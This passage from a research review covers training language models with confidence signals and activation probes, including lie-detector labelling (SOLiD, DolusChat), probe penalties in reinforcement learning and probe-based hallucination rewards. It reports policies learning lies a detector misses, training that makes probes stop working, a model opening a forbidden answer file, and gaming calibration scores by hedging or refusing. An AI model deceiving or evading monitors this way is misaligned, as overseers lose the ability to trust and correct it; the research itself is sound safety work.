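| Llama-3-8B, MedQA | calibration error 0.45, accuracy 50.7% | calibration error 0.11, accuracy 51.6% |
| Llama-3-8B, CommonsenseQA | calibration error 0.28, accuracy 68.6% | calibration error 0.29, accuracy 71.6% |

Both methods nearly eliminated calibration error on the kind of question used in training, with little or no loss of accuracy. The improvement was smaller on other tests and disappeared on CommonsenseQA. Damani and colleagues also prompted the model to analyse its uncertainty before stating its confidence. Without this analysis, the calibration error on HotpotQA was 0.09, so most of the improvement came from the reward.

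The TriviaQA experiments also suggest how much a purely faithful method could achieve. Before training, Llama's stated confidence had a calibration error of 0.346, while its sampling agreement had an error of 0.113. Training on correct answers reduced the error of its stated confidence to 0.023. A model that reported its sampling agreement perfectly would therefore achieve about 70% of that reduction. This is only one dataset, and the share would be much smaller on questions where the model repeats a misconception.

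*LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) uses the same reward as Damani and colleagues: 2q − q² for a correct answer and −q² for a wrong one, where q is the model's stated confidence. After training, the model stated low confidence in most of its wrong answers. The paper argues that the pre-trained model already had a confidence signal and that training improved how the model put it into words.

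Two papers try to use such a signal through a probe. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) estimates accuracy from the activations and steers the stated confidence towards that estimate, which improved calibration four- to sevenfold. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) takes the written reasoning of a reasoning model, replaces the stated confidence with a probe's score, and trains the base version of the model on the edited text. When the stated confidence was not replaced, the trained model was almost as badly calibrated as the original.

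### When the answers change to fit the statement

A model rewarded for matching its stated confidence to its internal confidence can change either one. Suppose it splits its answers 60/40 between two possibilities but always says it is certain. It can fix the mismatch by stating 60% confidence in the more frequent answer, or by giving the same answer every time and still claiming certainty. The second solution keeps the confident style that models already have, but it removes the evidence of doubt, much as rewarding certainty does.

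The risk is greatest when the trainer measures internal confidence on the policy during training, as Liu and colleagues do, because the target can change as the model trains. *From the Inside Out* (2026) reports that Qwen3-8B's internal confidence rose during training on competition mathematics and levelled off at about step 100. Liu and colleagues report that their method preserved accuracy and calibration. This is some evidence that the model did not become certain of its wrong answers, since that would have worsened its calibration.

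Eikema and colleagues measured the original model's confidence once, before training, so training the policy can't change the target. The policy's answers could still change until they no longer matched the confidence it learned to state. To test for this, Eikema and colleagues sampled twenty answers per question from OLMo 2 13B before training and twenty after, grouped them by meaning and compared the two distributions. These differed about as much as two sets of samples from the original model. In the DPO experiments, however, Zhang and colleagues found large changes in accuracy. Mistral's fell from 32.8% to 21.0% on TruthfulQA, and Llama's rose from 47.1% to 64.0% on OpenBookQA. Training evidently changed these models' answers as well as their stated confidence.

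Methods that train against correctness don't directly reward changes in internal confidence. *Rewarding Doubt* changed accuracy on TriviaQA by less than two percentage points in all five models tested, but stable accuracy doesn't show that the spread of answers stayed the same. A model may also become calibrated without becoming faithful. *The Illusion of Certainty* (2026) describes training that leaves a model's internal distribution sharp and puts the uncertainty into its stated confidence. Such a model could state 60% confidence in an answer that it gives every time.

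Damani and colleagues also checked whether a model's stated confidences in different answers to a question add up to no more than 100%, as they should when only one answer can be right. On HotpotQA the sums were close to 100%, but on other tests they were often higher, so the model was still too confident in answers that contradicted each other.

### Hedging everything

A model could also learn one cautious phrase and attach it to every answer. Squared error discourages this if the model can tell easy questions from hard ones. Suppose it is right 90% of the time on half the questions and 30% on the other half. Always saying 60% gets an average calibrated reward of −0.24, while saying 90% on the first half and 30% on the second gets −0.15. Calibration error is zero in both cases, so it can't distinguish them. AUROC can, because the constant 60% would score only 0.5.

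In Bani-Harouni and colleagues' tests on TriviaQA, AUROC rose from 0.59 to 0.86, and Llama went from mostly stating confidence of 8 or more out of 10 to using a wide range of numbers. Damani and colleagues' model reached an AUROC of 0.69 on HotpotQA, compared with 0.50 after training on correctness alone, so neither model was hedging every answer equally.

Eikema and colleagues found that OLMo 2 13B used the whole scale of hedges when it worked them into its sentences, but 94 of its 932 PopQA answers were less faithful than before training. The largest drops were on questions where it was confident and hedged too much. A variant that gave numbers instead of words had the highest cMFG, 0.81, but never stated a confidence above 80%. The version with hedges in the sentence used "very likely" or "certain", the hedges for confidence above 80%, in about 9% of its answers. A model can therefore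 get the best cMFG score without ever expressing high confidence, which is the weakness that the constant 50% hedge exposes.

The wording of the scale causes another problem. More than half of the answers with hedges in the sentence contained "impossible" or "almost impossible", because the scale uses these words for agreement of up to 20%. In one sample answer, the model wrote that it is "almost impossible" that Roger Michell directed the film *Two of Us*. A reader would take this as a denial, although Michell was the model's guess. The accuracy measure misses this problem because it counts any response containing the correct name as correct, even if the response calls that name impossible.

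A model could also improve its cMFG score by declining the questions it is worst at hedging, because Yona and colleagues exclude questions that a model declines to answer. The refusal rate rose from 1% with the ordinary prompt to 10% with the prompt asking for hedges. A trainer who uses cMFG should therefore report the refusal rate alongside it.

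## Using a lie detector to label preference data

A lie detector can also influence training indirectly, by selecting which responses people check carefully before the model is trained on their preferences. In work presented at NeurIPS 2025, Cundy and Gleave tested whether this makes models honest or trains them to tell lies that the detector misses.

### Rationing careful review

Checking a model's responses thoroughly is expensive. Cundy, in *Peril and Potentials of Training with Lie Detectors*, says that searching one transcript from a coding assistant for deception could cost thousands of dollars. Quicker checks can reward the wrong responses. A reviewer who can't tell whether a program works may prefer the response that claims it does, and a model can make that claim whether or not it is true.

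The experiments therefore assume two groups of labellers. Low-cost labellers prefer a lie to the truth when they don't notice the lie, while high-cost labellers notice lies and prefer the truth. Cundy and Gleave's procedure, Scalable Oversight via Lie Detectors (SOLiD), divides the work between them:

1. High-cost labellers mark a small sample of responses as truthful or deceptive.
2. The developer trains a probe on that sample.
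3. The probe scores all the other responses. Those it flags go to high-cost labellers, and the rest go to low-cost labellers.
4. The labellers' preferences train the policy, through either DPO or GRPO.

The detector affects the policy only through these labels. It doesn't score the responses that the policy writes during reinforcement learning.

### DolusChat and the training runs

Cundy and Gleave built the DolusChat dataset for these experiments, with 65,000 examples written by GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash. Each example has background facts, a user's question, a truthful answer and a deceptive one. The AI has a reason to hide at least one of the facts. In one example, a fault in an educational app's filter has led it to recommend unsuitable content to children, and the company's chief financial officer asks whether anything unusual has happened recently. The truthful answer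 reports the fault, and the deceptive one denies any incidents.

The prompt contains the relevant facts, so a false answer can't be due to a gap in what the model learned during pre-training. This makes it easier to tell a lie from a reinforced error, although a model can still misread its prompt.

The researchers used 5% of the examples for the detector, 5% for the final test and the remaining 58,500 for preference training. The detector is the middle-layer probe described earlier, trained by logistic regression. It had an AUROC of 0.993 on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the study's main model. A probe built on features from a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations into parts that are easier to interpret, reached 0.903. Some experiments used Llama models with one or three billion parameters.

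For each run, the researchers first trained the model to imitate the preferred responses, which produced the reference model. They then either trained the model on the pairs with DPO or trained a reward model on the pairs and used it for GRPO. The GRPO runs sampled eight responses per prompt, 150,000 in total, usually with β set to 0.1.

### The payoff for lying

No people took part in the labelling. Instead, a formula simulated their choices from three rewards: 2 for an undetected lie, 1 for the truth and −1 for a detected lie. If the truthful response has reward R_t and the deceptive one has reward R_d, then

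$$P(\text{truth preferred})=\frac{e^{R_t}}{e^{R_t}+e^{R_d}}.$$

An undetected lie is therefore preferred to the truth 73% of the time. For a detected lie, the paper gives this probability as 5%, but its formula and rewards give 1/(1 + e²), or about 12%. *Avoiding AI Deception* (2025), a summary of the same work, also implies 12%. A probability of 5% would require a reward of about −2 for a detected lie.

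If a policy picked its lies at random from those in the dataset, the detector would catch a share of them equal to its TPR. The average lie would then earn

$$-1\times \text{TPR}+2\times(1-\text{TPR})=2-3\times\text{TPR}.$$

On average, a lie earns more reward than the truth only if the detector's true positive rate (TPR) is below one third. If we count preferences instead of rewards, a random lie wins more than half of its comparisons with the truth only if the TPR is below about 38%. On either measure, a detector that catches half of all lies should make lying a bad strategy, provided that the policy can't tell which lies the detector will catch.

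By the same calculation, the detector isn't needed in the main experiment, where half of the responses are lies. With a TPR of 80% and an FPR of 1%, SOLiD needs about 54,600 high-cost reviews for 120,000 responses. Reviewing that many at random would catch 45.5% of the lies, which is also enough to make telling the truth more rewarding than lying.

However, suppose only a tenth of the responses are lies and the developer trains a detector on just 300 of them, which gives a TPR of 80% at an FPR of 5%. SOLiD needs 18,000 reviews, and the average reward for a lie is −0.4. The same number of random reviews would catch only 15% of the lies, and the average reward would be 1.55. (The paper prints 1.475, but its formula gives 1.55.) Random reviews would therefore leave an incentive to lie, while SOLiD would not, as long as the policy doesn't learn to evade the detector.

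### How often the trained models lied

The table gives three of the trained policies, each tested on 100 prompts. The truth earns 1 in every row.

| Training method | Detector's TPR | Average reward of a random lie | Lies after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 57% | 0.29 | 93% |
| DPO | 82% | −0.46 | 15% |
| GRPO | 95% | −0.85 | 8% |

Before this training, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct lied in about 22% of its responses, mostly when the prompt said that outsiders had compromised the assistant and were forcing it to lie, or when the lie was harmless. After it, two of the three policies lied less than that, even though low-cost labellers favoured any lie the detector missed.

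The result at a TPR of 57% is the opposite of what the payoff for random lies predicts. More generally, GRPO policies were overwhelmingly deceptive when the TPR was below about 70%. At 70%, a random lie earns −0.1, which is 1.1 less than the truth, so a policy that only learned to lie more often would have lowered its reward.

The policy must therefore have learned which lies the detector misses. If a share s of its lies go undetected, lying gets an average reward of 3s − 1, which is more than telling the truth gets when s is above two thirds. A detector with a TPR of 57% misses only 43% of the lies in the dataset. The policies' lies almost never triggered the detector at the threshold used in training, which supports this explanation. A detector's TPR depends on the lies it is tested on, and training in these runs changed which lies the policies told.

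The GRPO policy trained at 57% only partly evaded the detector. Most of its lies scored below the training threshold, but many of these still scored well above truthful responses. A lower threshold on the same detector would catch more of them but also produce more false alarms.

DPO was much less sensitive to the detector's quality. Cundy and Gleave report that DPO policies lied in under 25% of responses at realistic TPRs. *Avoiding AI Deception* reports that they lied in at most 65% of responses, even with the weakest detectors, and on average half as often as GRPO policies.

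### Why GRPO and DPO differ

Both methods start from the same prompts and labelled pairs, so Cundy and Gleave attribute the difference to exploration. GRPO is on-policy, meaning the policy trains on its own responses. If any of these responses are lies of a kind that labellers preferred, training makes such lies more common, and the policy can generate variations on them.

DPO is off-policy and trains on only one fixed pair of responses to each prompt, so it has little evidence about which features of a lie made labellers prefer it. But it can learn how often labellers prefer lies overall. By the formula, labellers prefer the lie in 23% of comparisons at a TPR of 82%, and the DPO policy roughly followed that preference, lying 15% of the time. At a TPR of 57%, they prefer the lie in 38% of comparisons, but the GRPO policy lied 93% of the time because it found the lies that the reward model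 scored highest.

To help a policy do this, the reward model must first learn to distinguish lies the detector misses from lies it catches. The reward model isn't given the detector's flags, so it has to infer the difference from which responses labellers preferred. The table shows estimates of how many lies win their comparisons among the 58,500 training pairs, using the 73% and 12% probabilities.

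| Detector's TPR | Undetected lies preferred | Detected lies preferred |
|---|---|---|
| 68% | about 13,700 | about 4,700 |
| 91% | about 3,800 | about 6,300 |

At a true positive rate (TPR) of 68%, the detector misses three quarters of the lies that the simulated labellers prefer, so the reward model has many examples to learn from of lies that escape detection. At 91%, the detector catches most of the preferred lies, and they win only because the labellers choose partly at random. Undetected lies are then rarer among the winners and harder to distinguish from the lies that won by chance.

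In one experiment, Cundy and Gleave gave GRPO a stronger reward model, which learned the assigned rewards directly and so had access during training to which lies the detector had flagged. With this model, policies became honest only above a TPR of about 75%, compared with about 60% for the ordinary reward model. The size of the difference is uncertain, because the paper elsewhere puts the threshold for the ordinary model at 70% to 75%. But the direction is worrying, since developers usually want better reward models.

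The reward model's ability to recognize undetected lies doesn't fully explain how often the policy lied. At a TPR of 88%, the stronger reward model recognized about 35% of the undetected lies, and the resulting policy lied about 25% of the time. At a TPR of 70%, it recognized about 55%, but the policy lied about 90% of the time. Cundy and Gleave doubt that this modest improvement in recognition could cause such a large increase in lying. One possible reason is that GRPO can reinforce a single kind of undetected lie on many prompts if it reliably scores well, even when the reward model misses other kinds.

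### The KL penalty

The KL penalty can also keep a policy honest if its reference model is honest. In *Avoiding AI Deception*, Cundy and Gleave varied the penalty's strength, β, at two settings of the detector. When the detector's TPR was about 68%, deception fell from a peak of 95% to as little as 25% as β rose from 0 to 0.5. When β was below 0.05, about 90% of responses were undetected lies, and the writing got worse as β fell. When the TPR was about 91%, β made much less difference.

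Suppose, as a simplification, that 5% of the reference model's responses are lies the detector would miss and the rest are truthful. An undetected lie earns one point more than the truth, so the earlier formula for majority voting under a KL penalty applies with p = 0.05. It gives undetected lies a probability of 28% at β = 0.5 and 99.9% at β = 0.1. The first figure is close to the observed 25%, but this is partly luck, because a learned reward model need not score responses on the same scale as the assigned rewards. The calculation still shows why a penalty that looks substantial may have little effect once a policy has found lies that earn more reward than the truth.

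It also suggests that the penalty isn't the main reason for honesty at the higher TPR. If the penalty were stopping the policy from lying to earn more reward, weakening it should have led to many more lies. Cundy and Gleave think the reward model had been trained on too few undetected lies to learn what distinguished them, so lying would have earned the policy little extra reward at any β.

Varying β made no significant difference for DPO. At a TPR of about 90%, DPO policies lied in fewer than 10% of responses even when β was very low.

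### Larger models and a second set of experiments

Using larger models could affect these results in either direction. A larger model usually gives a more accurate detector, and the probe's AUROC rose from 0.981 on the 1-billion-parameter Llama to 0.995 on the 70-billion one. But a larger reward model can learn from fewer examples which lies the detector misses. In the original GRPO experiments on models with one, three and eight billion parameters, Cundy and Gleave found no clear trend with size, although all three models were mostly honest when the detector's TPR was above 90%.

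*Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2026) repeats the experiments on Llama models with up to 405 billion parameters and Qwen models with up to 32 billion. Cundy and Gleave also worked on this paper, so it isn't an independent replication. It uses a training method closely related to GRPO and adjusts β during training so that every policy drifts about equally far from its reference. A fixed β would have let models of different sizes drift by different amounts.

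At a TPR of 99%, the share of responses that were undetected lies fell from 34% for the smallest Llama model to 14% for the largest. A lie counted as undetected if it scored below a strict threshold, which was the same in every experiment. The downward trend was robust for Llama at TPRs of 80% or more. For Qwen, it was clear at 90% and 99% but not at 70% or below.

To test how the detector influences the policy, Hollinsworth and colleagues also measured how often each reward model scored an undetected lie above an honest response. This happened less often when the detector's TPR was higher, and policies told more undetected lies when it happened more often in their reward models. Both correlations fit Cundy and Gleave's explanation.

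Larger reward models favoured undetected lies more strongly when the detector's true positive rate was 80% or less, as Cundy and Gleave had feared. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that larger policies still lied less because they started from more honest reference models. In most of their comparisons, the reference model's rate of undetected lies predicted the final rate about as well as the reward model's preference did. These are correlations, so a third factor might explain both.

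By the researchers' measure, the smallest original models deceived in about 80% of responses, and the largest in fewer than 20%. Small models also invent details that aren't in the prompt, and the judge may count those mistakes as deception. The fall from 34% to 14% as models get larger therefore partly reflects better starting models, and it doesn't show that using a detector would reduce lying in a large model that already tended to lie.

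### Leaving out the high-cost labellers

A variant called SOLiD-Defer gives flagged responses a reward of −1 without review. In the main experiment, with a TPR of 80% and an FPR of 1%, this would save 48,600 high-cost reviews. However, false alarms then affect training directly, because a truthful response that the detector flags gets the same reward as a detected lie.

Cundy and Gleave found that this variant worked about as well as the original at TPRs of up to 90%, but deception rose again between 90% and 100%. They suggest that false alarms may have given the reward model extra information about the detector. But the evidence is preliminary, and much of the concern comes from one policy trained at a TPR of 95%.

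Hollinsworth and colleagues didn't find this increase. At TPRs of 90% or more, both versions produced roughly 10% to 20% undetected lies. This is partly because their detector made few mistakes on DolusChat. On the 8-billion-parameter Llama, it wrongly flagged only about 10% of truthful responses while catching every lie. But SOLiD-Defer also matched the standard procedure when a detector trained on other data flagged about half of the truthful responses. Hollinsworth and colleagues speculate that the most clearly honest responses still received higher rewards on average, but they didn't test this.

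### How far to trust the lie rates

All the reported lie rates depend on GPT-4o's judgment of whether each response was deceptive. In the original experiments, GPT-4o agreed with human labels on 91 of 100 responses, and in three of the nine disagreements the human label was wrong. But its instructions gave a refusal as an example of a truthful response, so a policy that withheld information by refusing to answer would have been counted as honest.

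Hollinsworth and colleagues gave the judge a third option, "ambiguous", for refusals and unclear answers. They also told it to count as deception any attempt to make the reader believe something that the prompt's facts don't support. The judge labeled only 4.6% of responses "ambiguous", so refusals probably don't explain the low lie rates. The broader definition of deception had a larger effect. The table compares the two judges on 200 responses from each stage of a run with the 8-billion-parameter Llama at a TPR of 70%.

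| Model | Original judge | Revised judge |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 23.5% deceptive | 30.0% deceptive |
| Reference model | 39.0% deceptive | 47.0% deceptive |
| Trained policy | 57.5% deceptive | 74.0% deceptive |

The gap is largest for the trained policy, and a human who didn't know either verdict agreed with the revised judge in 28 of the 33 cases where the two judges differed. The original judge therefore missed more deception after training than before it. The deception rates in the 2025 paper are probably too low, especially for the policies that had changed most. The revised judge also makes mistakes, and agreed with human labels 86% of the time.

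Even when scored by the original judge, the policy lied less in this run than the GRPO policies in the 2025 paper at similar TPRs. Deception also rose less steeply as the TPR fell. Hollinsworth and colleagues think the most likely causes are the different control of drift and the reward model's shorter training. So the turning point near 70% depends on the training setup as well as the detector.

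The simulated labellers also limit what the experiments can show. Their choices depend only on whether a response is true and whether the detector flagged it, and DolusChat has no measure of helpfulness. Real low-cost labellers would be useful mainly because they can tell a good honest answer from a poor one. Every comparison in the experiments is also between a truth and a lie, whereas many real pairs would contain two honest responses. The direction of the resulting bias is hard to predict, because the simulated low-cost labellers favour lies more consistently than most people would, but the high-cost labellers always notice them.

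Both papers train policies only on DolusChat, where the lies concern facts in the prompt. This makes lies easy to verify, but it excludes cases in which a model hides something only it knows, where a detector that reads activations would be most useful. The models had also already been trained for honesty, and Cundy and Gleave caution that results may differ for models that haven't been.

The most serious limitation is that the detector misses most of the lies a model tells without being instructed to. Hollinsworth and colleagues had their models write deceptive responses to DolusChat prompts, usually by instructing them to deceive, but in a minority of cases the models deceived without the instruction. The detector separated the instructed lies from truthful responses almost perfectly. At its usual threshold, however, it caught only 9% of the spontaneous lies by the 8-billion-parameter Llama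 model and 2% of those by the 70-billion-parameter one. Training the detector on the model's own responses didn't solve the problem.

The researchers don't consider this strong evidence that the detector is broken, because many of the spontaneous lies were borderline. Still, spontaneous lies are closer than instructed ones to the lies a developer would want to catch. If the detector catches 9% of them, the average spontaneous lie earns 2 − 3 × 0.09 = 1.73, well above the reward for telling the truth, so the policy would gain by lying even if it learned nothing about which lies escape detection. A TPR of 95% on instructed lies is therefore weak evidence of how much a model would gain from its own lies.

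### The four recommendations

Cundy and Gleave recommend that developers who label data with a lie detector choose one with a true positive rate above 90% on relevant data. They also recommend preferring off-policy training, keeping a strong KL penalty towards a trusted, honest reference model, and monitoring separately for evasion.

A detector needs relevant training data to reach a high TPR without flagging many truthful responses. Hollinsworth and colleagues used a detector trained on text from other models to label the policy's own responses. With the 8-billion-parameter Llama and a high TPR, it flagged more than half of the truthful ones. Detectors trained on the MASK benchmark also kept deception on DolusChat low, but for Qwen they flagged over 30% of truthful responses at a TPR of 90%. A developer can therefore reach the recommended TPR on unfamiliar data and still need so many expensive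 reviews that the detector saves little.

Off-policy training has the strongest support in the original experiments, but DPO, an off-policy method, usually gives worse results than on-policy methods. The exploration that helps GRPO find lies the detector misses also helps it find better answers. Hollinsworth and colleagues left DPO out of their experiments because its limited exploration makes it a weaker test of the procedure, so the evidence that DPO is safer still comes from the original study.

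A strong KL penalty may be just as hard to maintain. Cundy and Gleave point out that developers are using increasingly low values of β to train reasoning models. At the values of 0.001 to 0.005 common in the reinforcement-learning runs described earlier, GRPO policies trained with a detector with a TPR of 68% would fall in the range where about 90% of responses were undetected lies. A penalty also preserves only the honesty the reference model already has. In the comparison of judges, imitating the preferred responses had raised deception from 30% to 47% before reinforcement learning began. A developer could avoid this by using the original model as the reference, or by training the reference only on responses that high-cost labellers have approved.

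Separate monitoring matters because the detector used in training can't show whether a policy has learned to evade it. For the 8-billion and 70-billion-parameter Llama models, Hollinsworth and colleagues retrained their probe on the finished policies' activations and found about the same rates of undetected lies as before. This makes it less likely that the results depend on using the original model's activations. But the new probe had the same design and was trained on the same kind of lies, so it could miss the same lies as the first.

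## Using probe readings as the reward in reinforcement learning

In SOLiD, the detector only determines which labeller sees a response. A trainer can also put a probe's score directly into the reward, where it affects every response the policy writes during reinforcement learning. The policy then trains on the probe's scores, including the wrong ones.

Papadatos and Freedman (2024), in *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy*, tried an early version of this. They trained a probe to recognise sycophantic responses from the activations of a reward model, and subtracted the probe's score S from the ordinary reward R:

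$$\hat R(x,y)=R(x,y)-\lambda\,S(x,y).$$

The researchers set the penalty's weight λ so that, among responses to the same prompt, the penalty varied three quarters as much as the reward. They then had the language model OpenChat-3.5 give feedback on 300 poems that the user claimed to like or dislike. For each poem, they sampled up to 32 responses and kept the one with the highest reward. Sampling more responses made the feedback follow the user's opinion more closely with the ordinary reward, but less closely when the penalty was included.

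This kind of selection doesn't change the model, so the model can't learn what the probe misses. The experiment shows that the probe is useful for ranking responses the model already writes. Reinforcement learning is a harder test of the probe because the model adapts to the probe's score over hundreds of updates.

### Three choices that set the pressure on a probe

Suppose a probe gives each response a penalty s(x, y). In a simplified form of an equation from Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, the average penalty depends on the policy's weights θ in two ways:

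$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}[s]=\mathbb{E}\big[s(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]+\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta s(x,y)\big].$$

Here ∇_θ is the gradient, which gives the effect of a small change in each weight. The term with the logarithm covers changes in which responses the policy writes. The other term covers changes in the score of the same response text, which can change because training alters the activations that the probe reads.

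A plain reward treats the probe's score as a fixed number, so the update uses only the log-probability term. Passing gradients through the probe adds the gradient of the score itself, so each update can directly adjust the activations to lower the score. The essay *The Future of Aligning Deep Learning systems* argues that this makes the probe easy to evade, because rotating one representation slightly takes much less training than changing a complex behaviour.

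A probe can read the policy being trained or a frozen copy of it. A frozen copy's reading depends only on the text, so the extra gradient term through the probe is zero. For this reason, *Breaking the Solver Bottleneck* (2026), which rewards a model for generating useful training tasks, freezes the model that the probe reads. It also tries combining several probes to keep the policy from overfitting to the quirks of one. If the probe reads the policy, its readings can drift during training even if no gradient passes through the probe, because every update changes the activations.

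A fixed probe may stop working as the policy's activations change, and retraining the probe lets it keep up. But in *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training*, Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, worries more about retrained probes. If training moves a concept where a fixed probe no longer finds it, a new probe can probably find it afterwards. Repeated retraining lets the probe find the concept each time it moves, and Nanda expects that this would eventually produce a model whose activations are hard for any probe to read.

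By these arguments, training puts the most pressure on the probe when gradients flow through it, less when the probe reads the policy and its score is used only as a reward, and the least when the probe reads a frozen copy of the policy instead. Retraining adds pressure in each case.

The essay's case for plain rewards is that they select among responses the policy already writes. Suppose 16 of 32 responses cheat, and the probe flags 90% of those and none of the honest ones. That leaves 16 honest responses and, on average, 1.6 cheating ones unflagged, so training mostly reinforces honesty. But this describes only the start of training. If undetected cheating earns more reward than honesty, its share can grow with each update, as the share of undetected lies did in Cundy and Gleave's GRPO runs.

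Fel and colleagues compared these designs on two tasks. In one, Qwen3.5-9B solved number puzzles and could look up the target number in a file that it was instructed in the prompt not to open. With ordinary GRPO, the share of attempts that opened the file rose from 15% to 100% within ten updates. A probe penalty almost eliminated this behaviour, with or without gradients, and by the end the model solved 96% to 98% of the puzzles honestly. In the other, the probe's score was the main reward for training Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B not to give harmful answers.

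The policies behaved well under both designs, but the designs affected the probe differently. The table gives balanced accuracy for the puzzles and AUROC for harmful answers.

| Probe | Puzzles, 150 updates | Harmful answers, 50 updates |
|---|---|---|
| Original, before training | 0.98 | 0.87 |
| Original, after training with gradients | 0.57 | 0.58–0.64 |
| Original, after training with a plain reward | 0.87–0.90 | 0.84–0.86 |
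| New, after training with gradients | 0.97–0.98 | 0.84–0.86 |

Training with gradients stopped the original probe from working, but new probes could still detect the information in the activations. In the harmfulness task, the original probe's performance fell about as much whether the researchers kept the training probe fixed or retrained it after every update. After 400 updates with gradients in one run, the original probe's AUROC had fallen to 0.30, meaning it usually ranked harmful answers below harmless ones, while new probes still scored 0.83 to 0.87. The training therefore didn't produce the unreadable model that Nanda expects, although the harmfulness results come from one run per setting, and training at a larger scale could have a much greater effect.

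### Teaching a model to correct its own claims

Most research on truth signals in activations uses them to detect hallucinations after the fact or to steer a model as it writes. *Hallucination-Aware Multi-Agent RAG via Internal Attention Rewards* (2026) uses them as a reward during training, in systems that look up documents before they answer. The most detailed experiment of this kind is *Features as Rewards*, which Prasad and colleagues released in February 2026. They trained Gemma-3-12B-IT, an instruction-tuned Google model, to respond to doubts about its own claims. Goodfire, the interpretability company where they work, describes a pipeline of four stages:

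1. As the policy writes a long factual answer, a probe reads its activations and marks the words that make up each checkable claim.
2. Another probe estimates the probability that the claim is a hallucination.
3. If the estimate is high enough, the policy sees the claim again in a separate context. It chooses whether to maintain, retract or correct the claim, and writes a response to match.
4. A probe for retractions or a probe for corrections scores the response, using the activations of a frozen copy.

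The retraction and correction probes need different training because a good retraction only has to identify the error and admit uncertainty, while a good correction must also supply the right fact. Gemini 2.5 Pro, using web search, produced the training labels for all four probes.

The original Gemma rates each response for legibility and relevance. The reward multiplies these ratings by the probe's score, so an unreadable or off-topic response gets a low reward even if the probe scores it highly. Prasad and colleagues expected retractions to be easier to learn than corrections, so they adjusted the reward during training to keep about 60 corrections for every 40 retractions. Without this adjustment, the policy might have retracted every doubtful claim, including ones it could have corrected. Training lasted 360 steps.

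### Where the 58% comes from

The paper reports that the trained policy is 58% less likely to hallucinate than the original model when it runs with the monitoring probes. At that rate, 100 hallucinations from the original model would fall to about 42. For each flagged claim, the system samples 32 responses and takes a majority vote on whether to retract or correct the claim. It then uses the response with the highest probe score among those that agree with the majority.

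| Source of the reduction | Hallucinations removed | Hallucinations left |
|---|---|---|
| The trained policy makes fewer errors | 10 | 90 |
| Corrections and retractions in the running text improve what follows | 35 | 55 |
| Corrections and retractions resolve errors | 13 | 42 |

Only 10 points come from a change in how the policy writes without help. The largest part, 35 points, comes from inserting each correction or retraction into the answer before the policy continues, which leads it to make fewer mistakes in the rest of the answer. This effect doesn't require the training. With the same probes and its own corrections inserted into the answer, the original Gemma achieved a reduction comparable to the 31% that the trained policy achieved when its corrections were kept out of the answer. The monitoring system alone can therefore produce more than half of the headline reduction.

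The monitor's errors also limit how well the corrections work. With corrections in the running text, 85% of the claims it flagged were hallucinations (its precision), and it caught 56% of all hallucinations (its recall, or TPR). Of those it caught, the policy corrected 22%, properly retracted 36% and mishandled 42%.

At these rates, the monitor catches about 31 of the 55 hallucinations in the table, and the policy resolves about 18 of them. The reported net gain is only 13, so some interventions probably introduced new errors. False alarms may have caused these errors. At a precision of 0.85, about five of the 36 flagged claims would have been true, and a policy that "corrects" a true claim may replace it with a false one.

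Withholding claims doesn't explain the 10-point improvement. Without corrections in the text, the trained policy made an average of 63.4 checkable claims per answer, compared with 63.6 for the original model. With corrections, the average fell to 59.1, a 7% drop that would have removed only about 7% of the hallucinations if the error rate per claim had stayed the same. Gemini compared 1,000 pairs of answers for completeness, clarity, specificity and accuracy, and preferred the trained policy's answer in 50.9% of them, so the answers evidently didn't become noticeably vaguer.

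Scores on most standard benchmarks barely changed. The clearest loss was on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, where accuracy fell from 69.2% to 67.2%. Prasad and colleagues consider the two models similar across the benchmarks, but the drop on a knowledge test is worth watching because the method is meant to make a model more factual.

### Cost, and a comparison with asking the model

Computing the probe rewards for the first 300 training steps cost about $3,818. Prasad and colleagues estimate that using Gemini with web search as the judge would have cost $344,064, about 90 times as much. The probe figure doesn't include the cost of the labels used to train the probes. Labels for simpler judgments can be cheap. In *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a reward probe on a frozen judge model needed 3,766 labels from GPT-4o, which cost about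 $2.43. Labels that require checking factual claims on the web cost more.

Prasad and colleagues also tested whether they needed probes. They sampled up to 256 corrections or retractions per hallucination from the original Gemma and chose the best one either with the probes or by prompting Gemma to rate each from 1 to 10. With 256 samples, selecting with the probes resolved nearly 15 percentage points more hallucinations than selecting by Gemma's ratings. Results with Gemma's ratings improved only slightly as the number of samples grew.

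The paper concludes that Gemma's activations contain a strong ranking of the responses, but that the model can't express this ranking when asked. The probes may have done better partly because they were trained on Gemini's verdicts on thousands of examples, while Gemma rated its responses without such training. Labelled verdicts also improved Zhang, Peng and colleagues' judge, so a fairer comparison would use a Gemma fine-tuned on the same labels as the probes.

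### Did the policy learn to fool the probe?

Prasad and colleagues conclude that learning the intended behaviour was easier for the policy than evading the probe. Part of their evidence is that Gemini rated more of the policy's corrections and retractions as successful as training progressed. If the policy had been learning only to get better probe readings, the reward could have risen without this improvement.

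The reward probes chose equally good responses when they read the trained policy's activations instead of the frozen copy's, at least in the single run tested. A developer therefore doesn't need to keep the frozen copy in memory after training. The result is weaker evidence that the policy hadn't learned to evade the probes, because the reward never depended on the policy's own activations, so training didn't directly reward distorting them. And if the policy had learned to write false corrections that got high probe scores because of their text, those corrections might well score highly on both models.

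Gemini's verdicts on the final results are the better check, but they aren't independent of the reward, because Gemini also labelled the probes' training data with the same prompts and tools. If Gemini accepts some kind of false claim, the probes learn to accept it too, training rewards the policy for making it, and the evaluation counts it as a success. Prasad and colleagues audited samples of the labels by hand, which reduces this risk. A grader with different sources, or human fact-checkers who didn't know which model wrote each answer, would reduce it further.

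Training was also short. The share of hallucinations that the policy corrected was still rising at step 360, and the paper acknowledges that evasion might become easier with more optimisation. Fel and colleagues' longer runs on harmful answers, which also used a frozen copy, show one way longer training can go wrong. At first, the harmfulness score on a set of harmful requests fell from 0.70–0.71 to 0.01. With more training, the answers turned into long moralising passages or repeated refusals, which the probe scored as harmless.

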